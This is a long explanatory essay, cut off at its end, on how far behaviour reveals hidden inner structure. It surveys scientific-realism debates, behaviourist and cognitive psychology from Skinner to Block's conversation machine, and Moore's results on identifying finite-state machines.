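Van Fraassen grants that electrons explain things but denies that this is a reason to believe in them. According to his constructive empiricism, a scientist who accepts a theory need believe only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that all its claims about observable things are true, including past and future things and things nobody will ever observe. Accepting the theory also involves a commitment to using it, for example in designing experiments.

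The mouse example does not support realism, because a mouse is observable. Anyone who believes that the mouse hypothesis is empirically adequate therefore already believes in the mouse. People who followed the rule "believe that the best explanation is empirically adequate" would reason about mice exactly as everyone else does, and would differ from realists only when the explanation involved something unobservable.

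Musgrave tries to show that this rule is incoherent. Rain explains why the streets are wet, but "everything looks as if it had rained" does not. Likewise, the claim that a theory is empirically adequate explains nothing, so someone who believes only that claim does not believe the best explanation. This is correct, but van Fraassen never said empirical adequacy explains the phenomena. He can use the theory to explain them and believe only part of it. Musgrave says he has not refuted constructive empiricism, only shown that its supporters cannot use inference to the best explanation as realists do.

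In the nineteenth century, Philip Gosse suggested that God had created the world in 4004 BC complete with fossils, exactly as if the geologists' history were true. Musgrave concedes that no geological evidence could count against this, and says that people rightly rejected it because it is a poor explanation. The hypothesis that a system uses a look-up table whose errors happen to match those of a faulty column machine is similar. Most people would reject both hypotheses without hesitation. But if two hypotheses can fit the evidence equally well and still differ in explanatory depth, a realist needs to explain why depth is a reason for belief.

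Realists have also challenged the distinction between observable and unobservable. Grover Maxwell argued in 1962 that people see things through air, windows, spectacles, binoculars and microscopes, with no natural point where seeing stops. Van Fraassen answers that a vague distinction can still have clear cases. The moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut could fly there and look, while nobody could get close enough to an electron to see it. But the line falls in some odd places. Capillaries are too narrow for the naked eye, so a constructive empiricist may suspend judgement about the vessels that completed Harvey's account of the circulation. Ian Hacking's example of dense bodies in blood platelets, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes suspending judgement harder to accept. Light microscopes and electron microscopes work by different physical processes,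 yet both show these bodies. If the bodies did not exist, the agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence.

A more serious difficulty is that constructive empiricists already believe many things that nobody has checked. Believing that geology is empirically adequate involves believing things about what a visitor to a beach would have seen 100 million years ago. If the evidence can justify those beliefs, it is not obvious why it can never justify a belief about molecules. Van Fraassen answers that believing in molecules adds a risk of error without adding any predictions. This allows a cautious person to stop at the observable, but it does not show that someone who goes further is unreasonable, and van Fraassen does not claim that it does.

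### The best of a bad lot

Scientists can choose only among the explanations that someone has thought of. Van Fraassen argued in 1989 that even if they rank these perfectly, the top one may be "the best of a bad lot". Suppose that, given the evidence, three known hypotheses have probabilities of 30%, 15% and 5%. The leading one is twice as probable as its nearest rival, but there is a 50% chance that the true explanation is one nobody has proposed.

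Musgrave's principle looks vulnerable to this. One of his own examples of a bad explanation is that Martians put marine fossils on mountain tops to surprise us. If someone had thought of no other explanation, the principle would seem to make their belief in the Martians reasonable. Devitt avoids this result by requiring an explanation to be good as well as best, plausible given what else we know, and better than any alternative that is likely to exist. If no explanation is good enough, we should suspend judgement. Under this stricter rule, an observer can still infer a carry inside the adding machine, because people know a lot about how engineers build calculators.

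The stricter rule moves the problem to background knowledge. Physicists use theories about other particles to judge whether a hypothesis about a new particle is plausible, and they reached those theories by the same kind of inference. Peter Lipton tried to use this dependence to defend realism. He argued that if scientists rank hypotheses reliably, the background theories that guide their ranking must be mostly true, so at least some earlier sets of hypotheses included a true one. To resist this conclusion, van Fraassen would have to deny that scientists rank hypotheses reliably, which is much more sceptical than worrying that they haven't thought of the true one. Lipton's argument is good against opponents who accept that scientists rank reliably, but it gives no independent reason to accept this.

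### Base rates

Colin Howson argued in 2000 that the no-miracles argument is an example of the base-rate fallacy, a mistake people often make about medical tests. Magnus and Callender describe a test that detects a disease in everyone who has it but also gives a positive result for 5% of those who do not. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 in every 1,000 will test positive, and only one of the 51 will be ill. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of having the disease, though many people would guess 95%.

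Now treat success as a test for truth. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate theories and 1% of them are true. If true theories succeed 95% of the time, 95 of the 100 true theories will succeed. If false theories succeed only 5% of the time, 495 of the 9,900 false ones will succeed too. That makes 590 successful theories, of which 95, or about 16%, are true. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. Writing T for "the theory is true" and S for "the theory is successful":

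P(T | S) = P(S | T) P(T) / [P(S | T) P(T) + P(S | not T) P(not T)]

= (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

Success is good evidence for the theory, making it 16 times as likely to be true, but the theory is still probably false. How likely a successful theory is to be true depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of candidate theories that are true. If the base rate were 5%, a successful theory would have an even chance of being true, and at 10% the chance would be about 68%.

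Nobody has a list of candidate theories or a count of the true ones. Magnus and Callender argue that this leaves realists with a dilemma about the base rate, the share of candidate theories that are true. To know the base rate, realists would need an independent way of telling which theories are true, and they would then have no use for the no-miracles argument. If they merely assume that the rate is high, they assume what antirealists deny.

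Realists have tried to answer the base rate objection in several ways. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that realists defend only well-established theories, which are a small subset of all candidates. The proportion of true theories is presumably higher in that subset. But those theories became established partly because they were successful, so a realist cannot use this success to raise the base rate and then count it again as the test result. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the medical comparison assumes random sampling, whereas scientists do not pick theories at random. According to Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, Henderson takes the high success rate of science as evidence that scientists' methods favour true theories. Boge and Dyck reply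 that this still sets no lower limit on the probability that a given theory is true.

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann showed how to set such a limit using P(S), the rate at which theories in a field succeed when tested. Let P(T) be the share of those theories that are true, and k the highest rate at which false theories succeed. Even if every true theory succeeded, P(S) could not exceed P(T) + k, so P(T) must be at least P(S) − k. For example, if 30% of the theories tested in a field succeed and false ones succeed at most 5% of the time, at least 25% of the theories are true. A successful theory in that field then has at least an 87.5% chance of being true. In the earlier example, 5.9% of the candidates succeeded, so the limit is 0.9%.

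Boge doubts that we can learn much about a new theory from the record of others. He imagines an untested weather forecaster in ancient Greece and asks why her colleagues' moderate success should make us trust her. Nyström argues that this does not make the reasoning fallacious, though he accepts that scientists in many fields may have too little data to estimate the rate. Dawid and Hartmann's reply seems to answer Howson's charge of a logical mistake, but it works only if k is small, and historians of science have given reasons to doubt that.

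In *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, Dyck (2023) thinks a purely probabilistic version of the no-miracles argument is unlikely to succeed, and considers whether realists would do better to treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation. This would not remove the problem, because someone who starts out thinking a theory is extremely unlikely to be true will not find it a plausible explanation of anything.

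### Rejected theories and unconceived alternatives

In 1981 Larry Laudan published a list of once-successful theories that scientists now reject. Chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Physicists explained heat flow by a fluid called caloric, and the behaviour of light by the ether, a medium thought to fill all space. Fresnel believed in the ether, so the theory behind the bright spot described something that does not exist. Laudan thought that for every successful past theory whose central terms still seem to refer to something real, there were about six whose terms do not.

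Philosophers often read this as an induction: most successful theories of the past were false, so most successful theories today are probably false too. Magnus and Callender reply that this argument also neglects base rates. Past successful theories may have been false because nearly all past theories were false, and the proportion of true ones may have risen since. A more modest reading, which needs no induction, treats each item on the list as a false theory that succeeded, and therefore as a reason to raise the 5% success rate for false theories in the calculation above. If that rate were 30% and the base rate 1%, a successful theory would have only about a 3% chance of being true.

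Realists usually shorten the list by removing theories that made no novel predictions or belonged to immature sciences, but the ether stays on it. Musgrave says instead that no sensible realist ever explained the success of a refuted theory by its truth. Such theories were only partly successful, and they had that success because they were partly true. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at rest in the centre, yet it correctly predicted when Mars would seem to move backwards across the sky. Copernicus explained that Mars seems to do this when the Earth, in its yearly orbit of the sun, overtakes it. Ptolemy had given Mars an extra circular motion with a period of one year, which matched the Earth's real motion, so his system contained a true account of how the Earth, the sun and Mars move relative to one another.

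This is a convincing explanation of Ptolemy's success, but only someone who already knew the Copernican theory could have given it. Ptolemy could not have said which part of his system was true. Likewise, a realist who says that current theories are partly true cannot say which parts are true.

Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues from the history of science that scientists have regularly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories. This matters because they often defend a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the same parts in the offspring. He never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material, although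 his evidence fitted that idea as well. Van Fraassen had pointed out that the true theory might not be among those scientists had considered, and Stanford offers historical evidence that it usually was not.

Some realists reply that there are now far more scientists, with better instruments, so they are less likely to miss a serious alternative. This is true of many fields, but able physicists worked with Newton's theory of gravity for two centuries before Einstein thought of a replacement. It is more helpful to ask how much a new theory would change. Chemists may one day describe the bond between hydrogen and oxygen in terms nobody has yet imagined, but it is hard to see how they could discover that water contains neither element. Stanford's argument is most worrying where the only evidence for a hypothesis is that its known rivals have failed.

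### Does realism meet the standards of science?

Putnam and other defenders of the no-miracles argument described realism as a scientific hypothesis about science. In *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, Frost-Arnold argues that it is a bad one, because scientists usually reject explanations that, like realism, neither make new predictions nor unify facts that had seemed unrelated. In a play by Molière, for example, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The biologist Hans Driesch offered a similar explanation around 1900, after finding that when he divided an early sea urchin embryo in half, each half could grow into a complete animal. He thought no machine could do this, so he posited an "entelechy", a non-physical factor that guides development. Driesch agreed with his critics that the entelechy led to no new tests.

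According to Frost-Arnold, the claim that successful theories are approximately true has the same defect. Adding "and this theory is approximately true" to quantum electrodynamics yields no new prediction about electrons. Realism also unifies the successes of physics and biology no better than the generalisation that mature sciences succeed, just as saying that opium has a dormitive virtue adds nothing to the generalisation that it makes people sleepy.

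A realist might say that realism does predict that scientists will rarely replace a successful theory with a radically different one. Frost-Arnold answers that this follows only if we also assume that scientists keep true theories once they find them. Scientists' preference for small changes over large ones would also make radical replacements rare. The realist could instead say that philosophers may use explanations that scientists would not accept. Frost-Arnold allows this, but it means giving up the claim that realism is itself a scientific hypothesis.

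The objection does not apply to ordinary scientific inferences. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams posited a planet beyond Uranus to explain why Uranus was off course. Astronomers then knew where to point a telescope, and they accepted the planet once they had seen it there. Positing sodium channels or molecules also leads to new experiments. Frost-Arnold's objection therefore weakens the wholesale argument but not Devitt's.

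### Narrower realisms

Many realists have responded to Laudan by trying to identify which parts of a theory deserve belief and believing only those. The other parts can then turn out false without undermining their realism.

Stathis Psillos, in *Scientific Realism* (1999), holds that we should believe the parts of a theory that produced its success. He thinks we have sufficient evidence for an unobservable thing if scientists needed it to derive successful predictions, above all novel ones. Newton's calculation of the speed of sound in air came out about 15% too low. Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected it by accounting for how a sound wave warms the air it compresses, too quickly for the heat to escape. Laplace thought that heat was caloric, but his correction does not depend on what heat is, so the later rejection of caloric does not show that the correction succeeded by luck.

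It is hard to tell which parts of a theory are idle while scientists are still using it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, critics suspect realists of crediting a theory's success to whichever parts scientists later kept. Fresnel and his contemporaries could not conceive of a wave without a medium, and would have called the ether essential. Psillos can say that they were wrong about what their own derivations required, which anyone could have checked by going through the mathematics. That test is fair, but it is harder to apply to a current theory than to an old one.

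John Worrall argued in 1989 that we should believe only in a theory's structure, meaning its account of how things are related, and not in its account of what those things are. His example was Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects. When light strikes glass head-on and the glass slows it by a factor of 1.5, the reflected fraction is ((1.5 − 1) / (1.5 + 1))², or 4%. Fresnel thought the equations described vibrations of the ether. In James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, the same equations describe electric and magnetic fields. Worrall believed in a structure when it yields successful predictions and scientists keep it after changing their minds about which things are related in that way.

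Structural realism deals well with this case, though few theories have equations that carry over so exactly into their successors. It also faces an objection that the mathematician Max Newman made in 1928 to a similar view of Bertrand Russell's. If we claim only that some relations with a certain structure hold among unobservable things, we claim almost nothing, because we can define such relations on any collection with enough members. To claim more, a structural realist has to specify which relations they mean, such as causal ones, and in doing so says something about what the things are like.

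In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking looked to experiments instead of theories. He became convinced that electrons are real when he learned of an experiment in which physicists changed the electric charge on a small metal ball by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, their positively charged counterparts. "If you can spray them," he concluded, "then they are real." He counted the ability to manipulate a thing to produce effects in something else as sufficient evidence that it exists. The experimenters might hold different theories about electrons, or change their theories later, and still use the same spray.

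Musgrave thinks it makes no sense to believe in a thing while believing nothing about it. If someone believes in hobgoblins but not that they are small, come at night or do housework, it is unclear what the belief amounts to. Hacking does not go that far, since his experimenters have to believe at least that electrons carry negative charge. But even such modest beliefs can be false. In the 1780s Joseph Priestley heated lead oxide in what he called inflammable air and obtained metallic lead. He thought the gas was phlogiston and that the oxide had become a metal by absorbing it. The gas was hydrogen, and it had removed oxygen from the oxide. Priestley was manipulating something unobservable and could use it to turn oxides into metals, but he was wrong about what it was and what it did.

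The sealed adding machine shows how the three standards differ. Psillos would want an observer to use the carry to predict errors nobody had yet seen, such as 163 for 71 + 82, and to find that the prediction depended on it. Worrall would believe that something passes from each column to the next in the way the arithmetic requires, but would leave open what it is. Hacking would want to reach inside and force a carry where none was due, so that 41 + 32 came out as 83.

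## What could psychologists infer about inner processes from behaviour?

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists had few ways to change a single step of a mental process directly. They worked mainly from behaviour, and they disagreed about whether to infer anything unobserved from it. Behaviourists wanted to relate what people and animals do to their surroundings and past experience, while cognitive psychologists wanted to describe the inner processes that connect them.

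### Skinner's objection to inner causes

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner (1950), in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, argued that psychologists who appeal to inner causes are tempted to stop their research too early. If a psychologist says that a rat presses a lever because it expects food, she still has to explain why it expects food, which is at least as hard as explaining the pressing. Skinner thought she would probably forget this and treat the expectation as the answer. He made the same complaint about appeals to nerve connections. He also joked that "CNS" stood for "Conceptual Nervous System" in theories whose inner states were neither mental nor physical.

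Skinner did not deny that inner events exist. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he described a chain with three links: an experimenter deprives an animal of water, the animal becomes thirsty, and it drinks. If deprivation reliably produces thirst and thirst reliably produces drinking, a law connects deprivation directly with drinking, and psychologists can leave out the thirst. Skinner's argument has the same form as Hempel's dilemma about theoretical terms.

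Neal Miller pointed out in 1959 that a theory of rats' drinking behaviour needs more laws if it leaves out thirst. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt water. She can then measure how much it drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water, or how much bitter quinine in the water it will tolerate. Connecting each treatment directly to each measure takes nine laws, but six are enough if each treatment affects thirst and thirst affects each measure. The simpler theory is also easier to refute. If dry food made rats drink more than salt water injections did, but tolerate less quinine, no single level of thirst would fit both results.

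Even so, "thirst" might be just a convenient label. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) distinguished two kinds of term that psychologists had been mixing up. An intervening variable summarises a relation between observable quantities. For example, saying that a wire has an electrical resistance of two ohms means that six volts will drive a current of three amperes through it. A hypothetical construct is something that scientists claim exists, such as the electron. Claims about it have "surplus meaning", so they could be false even if all the observed laws were true.

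Their main example came from Clark Hull, who, according to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, hoped to calculate the exact probability of each response on each trial. Hull gave this equation for an animal's habit strength, H:

H = M(1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of the reward, t its delay, t′ the interval between stimulus and response, and N the number of rewards. The other letters on the right, apart from e, are constants that Hull fitted to data. A psychologist need not multiply all four factors together and name the result. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted 15 ways of grouping them, which give 15 sets of intervening variables with identical predictions. Someone who accepts the equation cannot sensibly deny that habit strength exists. But if Hull also meant that rewards cause a particular change in the nervous system,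 that claim could be wrong even if the equation is right.

Writers can slip from one kind of term to the other without noticing. Psychoanalysts, for instance, may introduce "libido" as a name for a person's sexual needs and later explain symptoms by saying that it flows or gets dammed up. MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted hypothetical constructs but asked theorists to state them openly and make them compatible with physiology. Skinner did not need to do this because he made no claims about inner events.

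### Latent learning and the cognitive map

Hull's theory held that rewards strengthen connections between stimuli (S) and responses (R). Edward Tolman thought this left out the animal. *Place vs. Response Learning* quotes a former student who remembered Tolman adding an O for "organism" between the S and the R, changing the R to a B for "behaviour", and calling the result "SOB" theory.

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. The maze had 14 junctions, where one turn led onwards and the other into a blind alley. The first group always found food at the end, the second never did, and the third found none until day 11. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots the results over 22 days. During the first ten days, the rats that found no food improved a little, but much less than the first group. After a single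 meal in the maze, the third group abruptly improved to about the level of the first, and Ormrod (2008) reports that it later did better than the first.

If each reward only slightly strengthened the turns that led to it, the third group should have improved gradually from day 12, as the first group had from the start. Tolman concluded that these rats had already learned the maze but had lacked a reason to show it. He called this latent learning, and in 1948 he described what such rats learn as a "cognitive map".

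The experiment gives good evidence that animals can learn more than they show, but weaker evidence that they form a map. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticised the persistent claims that latent learning proves reward is unnecessary for learning and that only a map can explain it. The rats given no food may still have had some reward, since an experimenter took them out of the maze when they reached the end. They could also have learned which places tend to follow which, without learning distances or directions.

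*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) develops an explanation of this second kind. A successor representation records, for each place s, how often the animal can expect to visit every other place s′ from there, giving more weight to visits that come sooner. If M(s, s′) is that number and R(s′) is the reward at s′, the value of being at s is:

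V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

Before day 11, every R is zero, so no turn has a higher value than another. One meal makes R positive at the end of the maze and immediately raises the value of every place that tends to lead there. This would explain the sudden improvement. It would also make later learning depend on how the rats had moved around before, and the paper cites Karn and Munn's finding that the kind of earlier exposure rats have to a maze affects how they learn once there is a reward.

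A shortcut is a better test, because a rat that knows only which places follow which has no basis for choosing a path it has never taken. Tolman and two colleagues tried this in 1946. They trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked the path and offered 18 new ones arranged in a sunburst. Of the 53 rats they counted, 19 chose the path that led close to where the food had been. But a lamp had stood behind the food during training, so the rats might have headed for the light. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original, and found more shortcuts than chance would predict in only 17% of the experiments.

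It is also unclear how literally Tolman meant the map. MacCorquodale and Meehl classed his theoretical terms as intervening variables. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading Tolman's 1948 article in light of later cognitive psychology badly distorts it. *Ambivalent Tolman* attributes such readings partly to Tolman's ambiguous prose.

### Chomsky on new sentences

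Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) extended his account of animal learning to speech. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that the book's central terms lost their meaning outside the laboratory. Someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch" or "Clashes with the wallpaper", or might say nothing. Skinner could say that a different property of the painting controlled each remark, but he could identify the property only after hearing the remark, so his account could not predict what the person would say.

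Chomsky's argument for an inner grammar starts from the fact that most sentences people produce and understand are new to them. There is no limit to how many new sentences they could handle, and they can also tell which new strings of words are sentences. Memory is finite, so they cannot be checking each string against a stored list. Chomsky inferred that speakers have internalised a grammar, a finite set of rules that generates the sentences of their language. He wrote that a child learning to speak "has in some sense constructed the grammar for himself".

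Skinner's book offered an explanation of how people produce new phrases. Someone who has learned to say "the boy's gun", "the boy's shoe" and "the boy's hat" has acquired the frame "the boy's ___", and can put "bicycle" into it when the boy gets one. Kenneth MacCorquodale, who had written with Meehl about hypothetical constructs, defended the book in 1970. He accepted that it presented a hypothesis about speech rather than experimental proof, but said that Chomsky had not refuted the hypothesis and had attacked other behaviourists' views.

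Frames explain some new sentences, but Chomsky had already given examples that are hard to explain with frames. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "marking papers can be a nuisance" seem to fit the same frame. Without "can be", however, they become "struggling artists are a nuisance" and "marking papers is a nuisance". To choose the right verb, a speaker has to know how the first two words are related. Behaviourists could put frames inside other frames and add conditions for using them, but they would then be describing a grammar, and their disagreement with Chomsky would be about how people learn it.

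Novel sentences are therefore strong evidence against a memorised list, but they don't show which grammar a speaker has or how the brain applies it. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an imaginary creature called a wug, then a picture of two of them. Most of the children called them "wugs", a word they could not have heard before. A rule for plurals would explain this, but a neural network can also inflect new words without having a rule programmed into it. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network on the past tenses of English verbs, and it could form past tenses for verbs outside its training set.

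### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block's paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary machine that holds hour-long typed conversations using only a list, although a machine that could talk about anything would seem to need more if ordinary conversation is full of new sentences. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block's programmers store all those in which one party responds sensibly throughout, whatever the other party types.

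When a judge types the first remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types the next remark from it. After each later remark from the judge, it does the same with the stored conversations that begin with everything said so far. Its replies always fit what has gone before, because they come from conversations that are sensible throughout. But Block thought the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

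The list would be impossibly large. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that each character of ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information once the reader knows what came before. That gives about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible English texts of 1,000 characters (less than 200 words), while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say would shorten the list, but if the judge typed 500 of the 1,000 characters, the machine would still need about 10¹⁵⁰ entries.

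Block was arguing against the view that being intelligent simply means being able to respond sensibly to whatever someone says. An imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what a word means, even if nobody could build it. Anyone who agrees with Block about the toaster has to say that intelligence also depends on how a system produces its answers.

Psychologists who want to know how an actual system works can appeal to the size of Block's machine, which looks up whole conversations. Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that no physical store could hold all the conversations needed for a long enough conversational test, so a system that passes one must be doing something more economical. Block's machine therefore does not show that behaviour is poor evidence about internal computation. Whether existing language models are look-up tables is a separate question. The size argument leaves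 open the possibility that a system combines memorised phrases with general procedures, and it does not identify those procedures.

### Serial or parallel search

Psychologists had hoped that careful timing would reveal such procedures. In 1966 Saul Sternberg showed people up to six digits, one at a time, followed by a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it had not. They rarely made mistakes, and their answers took about 397 milliseconds plus 38 for each digit in the list. Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one by one, taking about 38 milliseconds for each.

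"Yes" and "no" answers slowed at the same rate as the list grew. If people stopped searching when they found the digit, they would get about halfway through the list on average before answering "yes", so each extra digit would add about 19 milliseconds to a "yes" answer instead of 38. Sternberg concluded that people search to the end even after finding the digit. He suggested that they might do this because comparing digits is faster than stopping after each comparison to check the result.

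In the early 1970s James Townsend showed that a parallel process could produce the same times as a serial one. Suppose four comparisons start together and share a fixed capacity. Each runs at a quarter of its full speed and would take an average of 152 milliseconds if it stayed at that speed. The first to finish takes an average of 38 milliseconds. Its share of the capacity then passes to the other three, and the next finishes an average of 38 milliseconds later. This continues until all four are done, after an average of 152 milliseconds, the same as four serial comparisons of 38 milliseconds each.

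A serial search and a parallel search with limited capacity can produce the same full distribution of times, as well as the same averages. Suppose a comparison running at full capacity finishes at rate v, with the same chance of finishing in each moment however long it has been running. When k comparisons share the capacity, each finishes at rate v/k, so the first of them finishes at rate k × v/k = v, which is the rate of a single serial comparison. Sternberg's straight line is therefore better evidence for a limit on capacity than for a serial search.

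### Anderson's mimicry argument

John Anderson made a more general argument in 1978, prompted by a dispute about mental images. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional figures and asked whether the figures had the same shape. The time people took to say "yes" increased linearly with the angle between the figures, from about one second to more than four. Some psychologists concluded that people rotate a picture-like representation. Zenon Pylyshyn and others thought people use sentence-like descriptions instead.

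Anderson argued that either theory could mimic the other. Let P be the process that the picture theory applies to its pictures. Suppose the descriptions preserve exactly the same distinctions as the pictures, so that a translation f turns each picture into a description and its inverse f⁻¹ turns the description back. The description theory can then use the process:

P* = f ∘ P ∘ f⁻¹

Read from right to left, P* turns a description into a picture, applies the picture theory's operation to it, and translates the result back into a description. Both theories then predict the same response to every stimulus. They can also predict the same response times if the translations are fast enough, or if the theorist adjusts the times of other steps to compensate. Anderson concluded that, without decisive physiological evidence, psychologists could not establish whether mental images are pictures or descriptions.

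In 1979, Frederick Hayes-Roth replied that translation takes time and machinery, so a theory that adds it will generally be more complicated and less efficient than the one it copies. Pylyshyn replied the same year that a theory of mental processes has to do more than match inputs and outputs. It should explain why response times depend on the angle, whereas the mimicking theory only copies that pattern from the theory it mimics. Another problem is that P*, as it stands, builds a picture partway through the process, so anyone who believes that people use P* already believes in mental pictures.

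A better mimic would work on descriptions directly. For example, it could store the coordinates of a figure's corners and turn them one degree at a time, taking 60 steps to turn the figure 60 degrees. But a single calculation could turn them the full 60 degrees, so the only reason to assume small steps is to fit the data. The picture theory has a similar weakness unless it explains why a mental picture must pass through the angles in between.

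Anderson's construction also requires the two representations to preserve the same distinctions. When the two figures in one of Shepard and Metzler's pairs had different shapes, they were mirror images. A representation that did not distinguish left from right would have made them look the same, but people could tell them apart. Behaviour can therefore show which information a person keeps, even when it does not show the form in which they keep it.

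### What helped in practice

Better timing experiments ruled out some of the alternatives. Suppose a task requires two comparisons, each taking 100 milliseconds, or 200 if the experimenter makes it harder. A serial process takes 200 milliseconds when both are easy, 300 when one is hard and 400 when both are. Two independent comparisons running in parallel take 100, 200 and 200, because the task ends when the slower one does. Townsend and Georgie Nozawa developed tests of this kind in the 1990s, which can distinguish a serial process from an independent parallel one, but not from every parallel process. If the comparisons share a fixed capacity, and the slower one gets all of it once the other finishes, the times are again 200, 300 and 400.

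Skinner gave another reason for caution about reaction times. His pigeons learned to stand ready in front of the disc they had to peck, and typically pecked about a third of a second after the signal. Giving them more food made them respond less often, but about as fast as before when they did. A fast response may therefore reflect the animal's position rather than the strength of an inner process. Sternberg's method partly avoids this problem, because his conclusion depends on the extra 38 milliseconds per digit, and being well prepared would mainly reduce the constant 397 milliseconds.

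Errors can reveal what information people store in memory. In 1964 R. Conrad showed people lists of letters and asked them to write the letters down from memory. When they made mistakes, they tended to substitute letters that sounded similar, such as V for B, although they had only seen the letters. This suggests that they had remembered the sounds. Someone who thinks they stored only the shapes would have to explain why they confused letters that sound alike.

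Damage and temporary interference with the brain can provide evidence about inner processes that normal behaviour cannot. In 1996 Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to find food in one arm of a cross-shaped maze, always starting from the same arm. When started from the opposite arm after about a week of training, most rats went to where the food had been. After about two weeks, most made the turn they had practised, which took them to the wrong arm. An injection that temporarily silenced the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, removed the early preference for the place. Silencing the caudate nucleus, another brain region, after two weeks made the rats go to the place again. They had apparently kept their knowledge of the place while a habit controlled their behaviour.

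Rats with the same training behaved differently depending on which part of the brain the experimenters had silenced by injection. A law that linked training directly to behaviour would need an exception for each injection, so it was worth studying the inner processes between the two, the middle link in Skinner's chain. But each kind of damage does not necessarily remove a separate component. In 1995 David Plaut reported that damage to a neural network trained to read could impair its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, or the reverse, although the network had no separate part for either.

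Agreement between measures is stronger evidence for an unobserved quantity when the measures could have disagreed. MacCorquodale and Meehl give the example of an electric current, which scientists can measure by how much silver it deposits or how far it moves a needle. No definition guarantees that the two methods will give the same answer. Hull took a similar risk when he proposed that the speed of a response, its probability and its persistence after rewards stop all depend on one quantity, because these measures would then have to rise and fall together. But Skinner could reply that their agreement might only reflect the number of rewards an animal has had.

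Recordings from the brain and experiments that silence parts of it provide more independent checks. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus that became active when the rat was in a particular place. Together with Packard and McGaugh's results, this is strong evidence that rats represent places and use those representations to find their way. But it does not show that rats used a map in every experiment that seemed to reveal one. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that recordings of cells that track the direction of a rat's head, and studies of damage to the hippocampus, count against the idea that rats use a map to take shortcuts in Tolman's sunburst maze.

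## How much of a system's inside does its behaviour fix in principle?

Psychologists see only a small sample of what a person or a rat would do, but mathematicians have asked what an observer could infer from far more behaviour than anyone could record. Their answers depend on what the observer already knows about the system. For example, an observer cannot tell from the 10,000 sums on the display whether the sealed adding machine looks them up or works in columns. But an observer who already knows that it works in columns can deduce all 200 of its stored facts from the sums.

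### Machines that behave alike

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what experiments could reveal about a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. The machine's output depends on its current state, and its next state depends on its current state and the input. The experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the outputs but cannot open the machine.

The simplest machine that behaves like a lamp with one on/off button has two states, one lit and one dark. Another machine with the same behaviour has four states in a ring, alternately lit and dark, and each press moves it to the next. No sequence of presses can distinguish the two. Moore proved that among machines that behave identically, only one has the fewest states, if we ignore what the states are called. An experimenter can at best identify this simplest machine, which may not be the one being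 tested.

Even that requires an assumption about size. A lamp that ignores every 1,001st press behaves normally for the first 1,000, so an experimenter who stops there cannot tell it from a normal one. Moore showed that for any finite experiment on a machine, another machine that behaves differently could have given the same results. The problem disappears if the experimenter knows that the machine has at most n states, because two such machines that behave differently will give different outputs for some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs. The faulty lamp has 1,001 states, so 2,001 presses are more than enough to expose it.

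Moore also needed to assume that the machine can get from any of its states to any other. A safe that locks permanently after one wrong code does not meet this condition, so someone who has only one such safe and enters a wrong code cannot find out what the other codes would have done.

Behaviour can still show that a machine must distinguish between certain sequences of past inputs. Suppose an adding machine receives its digits one column at a time, starting with the units, and must output each digit of the answer before the next column arrives. If the units were 7 and 8, then 4 and 3 in the tens must give 8. If the units were 7 and 1, the same 4 and 3 must give 7. The machine must therefore be in different states in the two cases, even if it uses a look-up table. (The original table machine did not need different states because it received both numbers whole.) But the behaviour does not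 show whether the machine records only the carry or stores every digit it has received.

### Recovering a network's weights

Moore assumed very little about what was inside his machines. An observer who knows that a system is a neural network of a particular design can learn much more from its behaviour.

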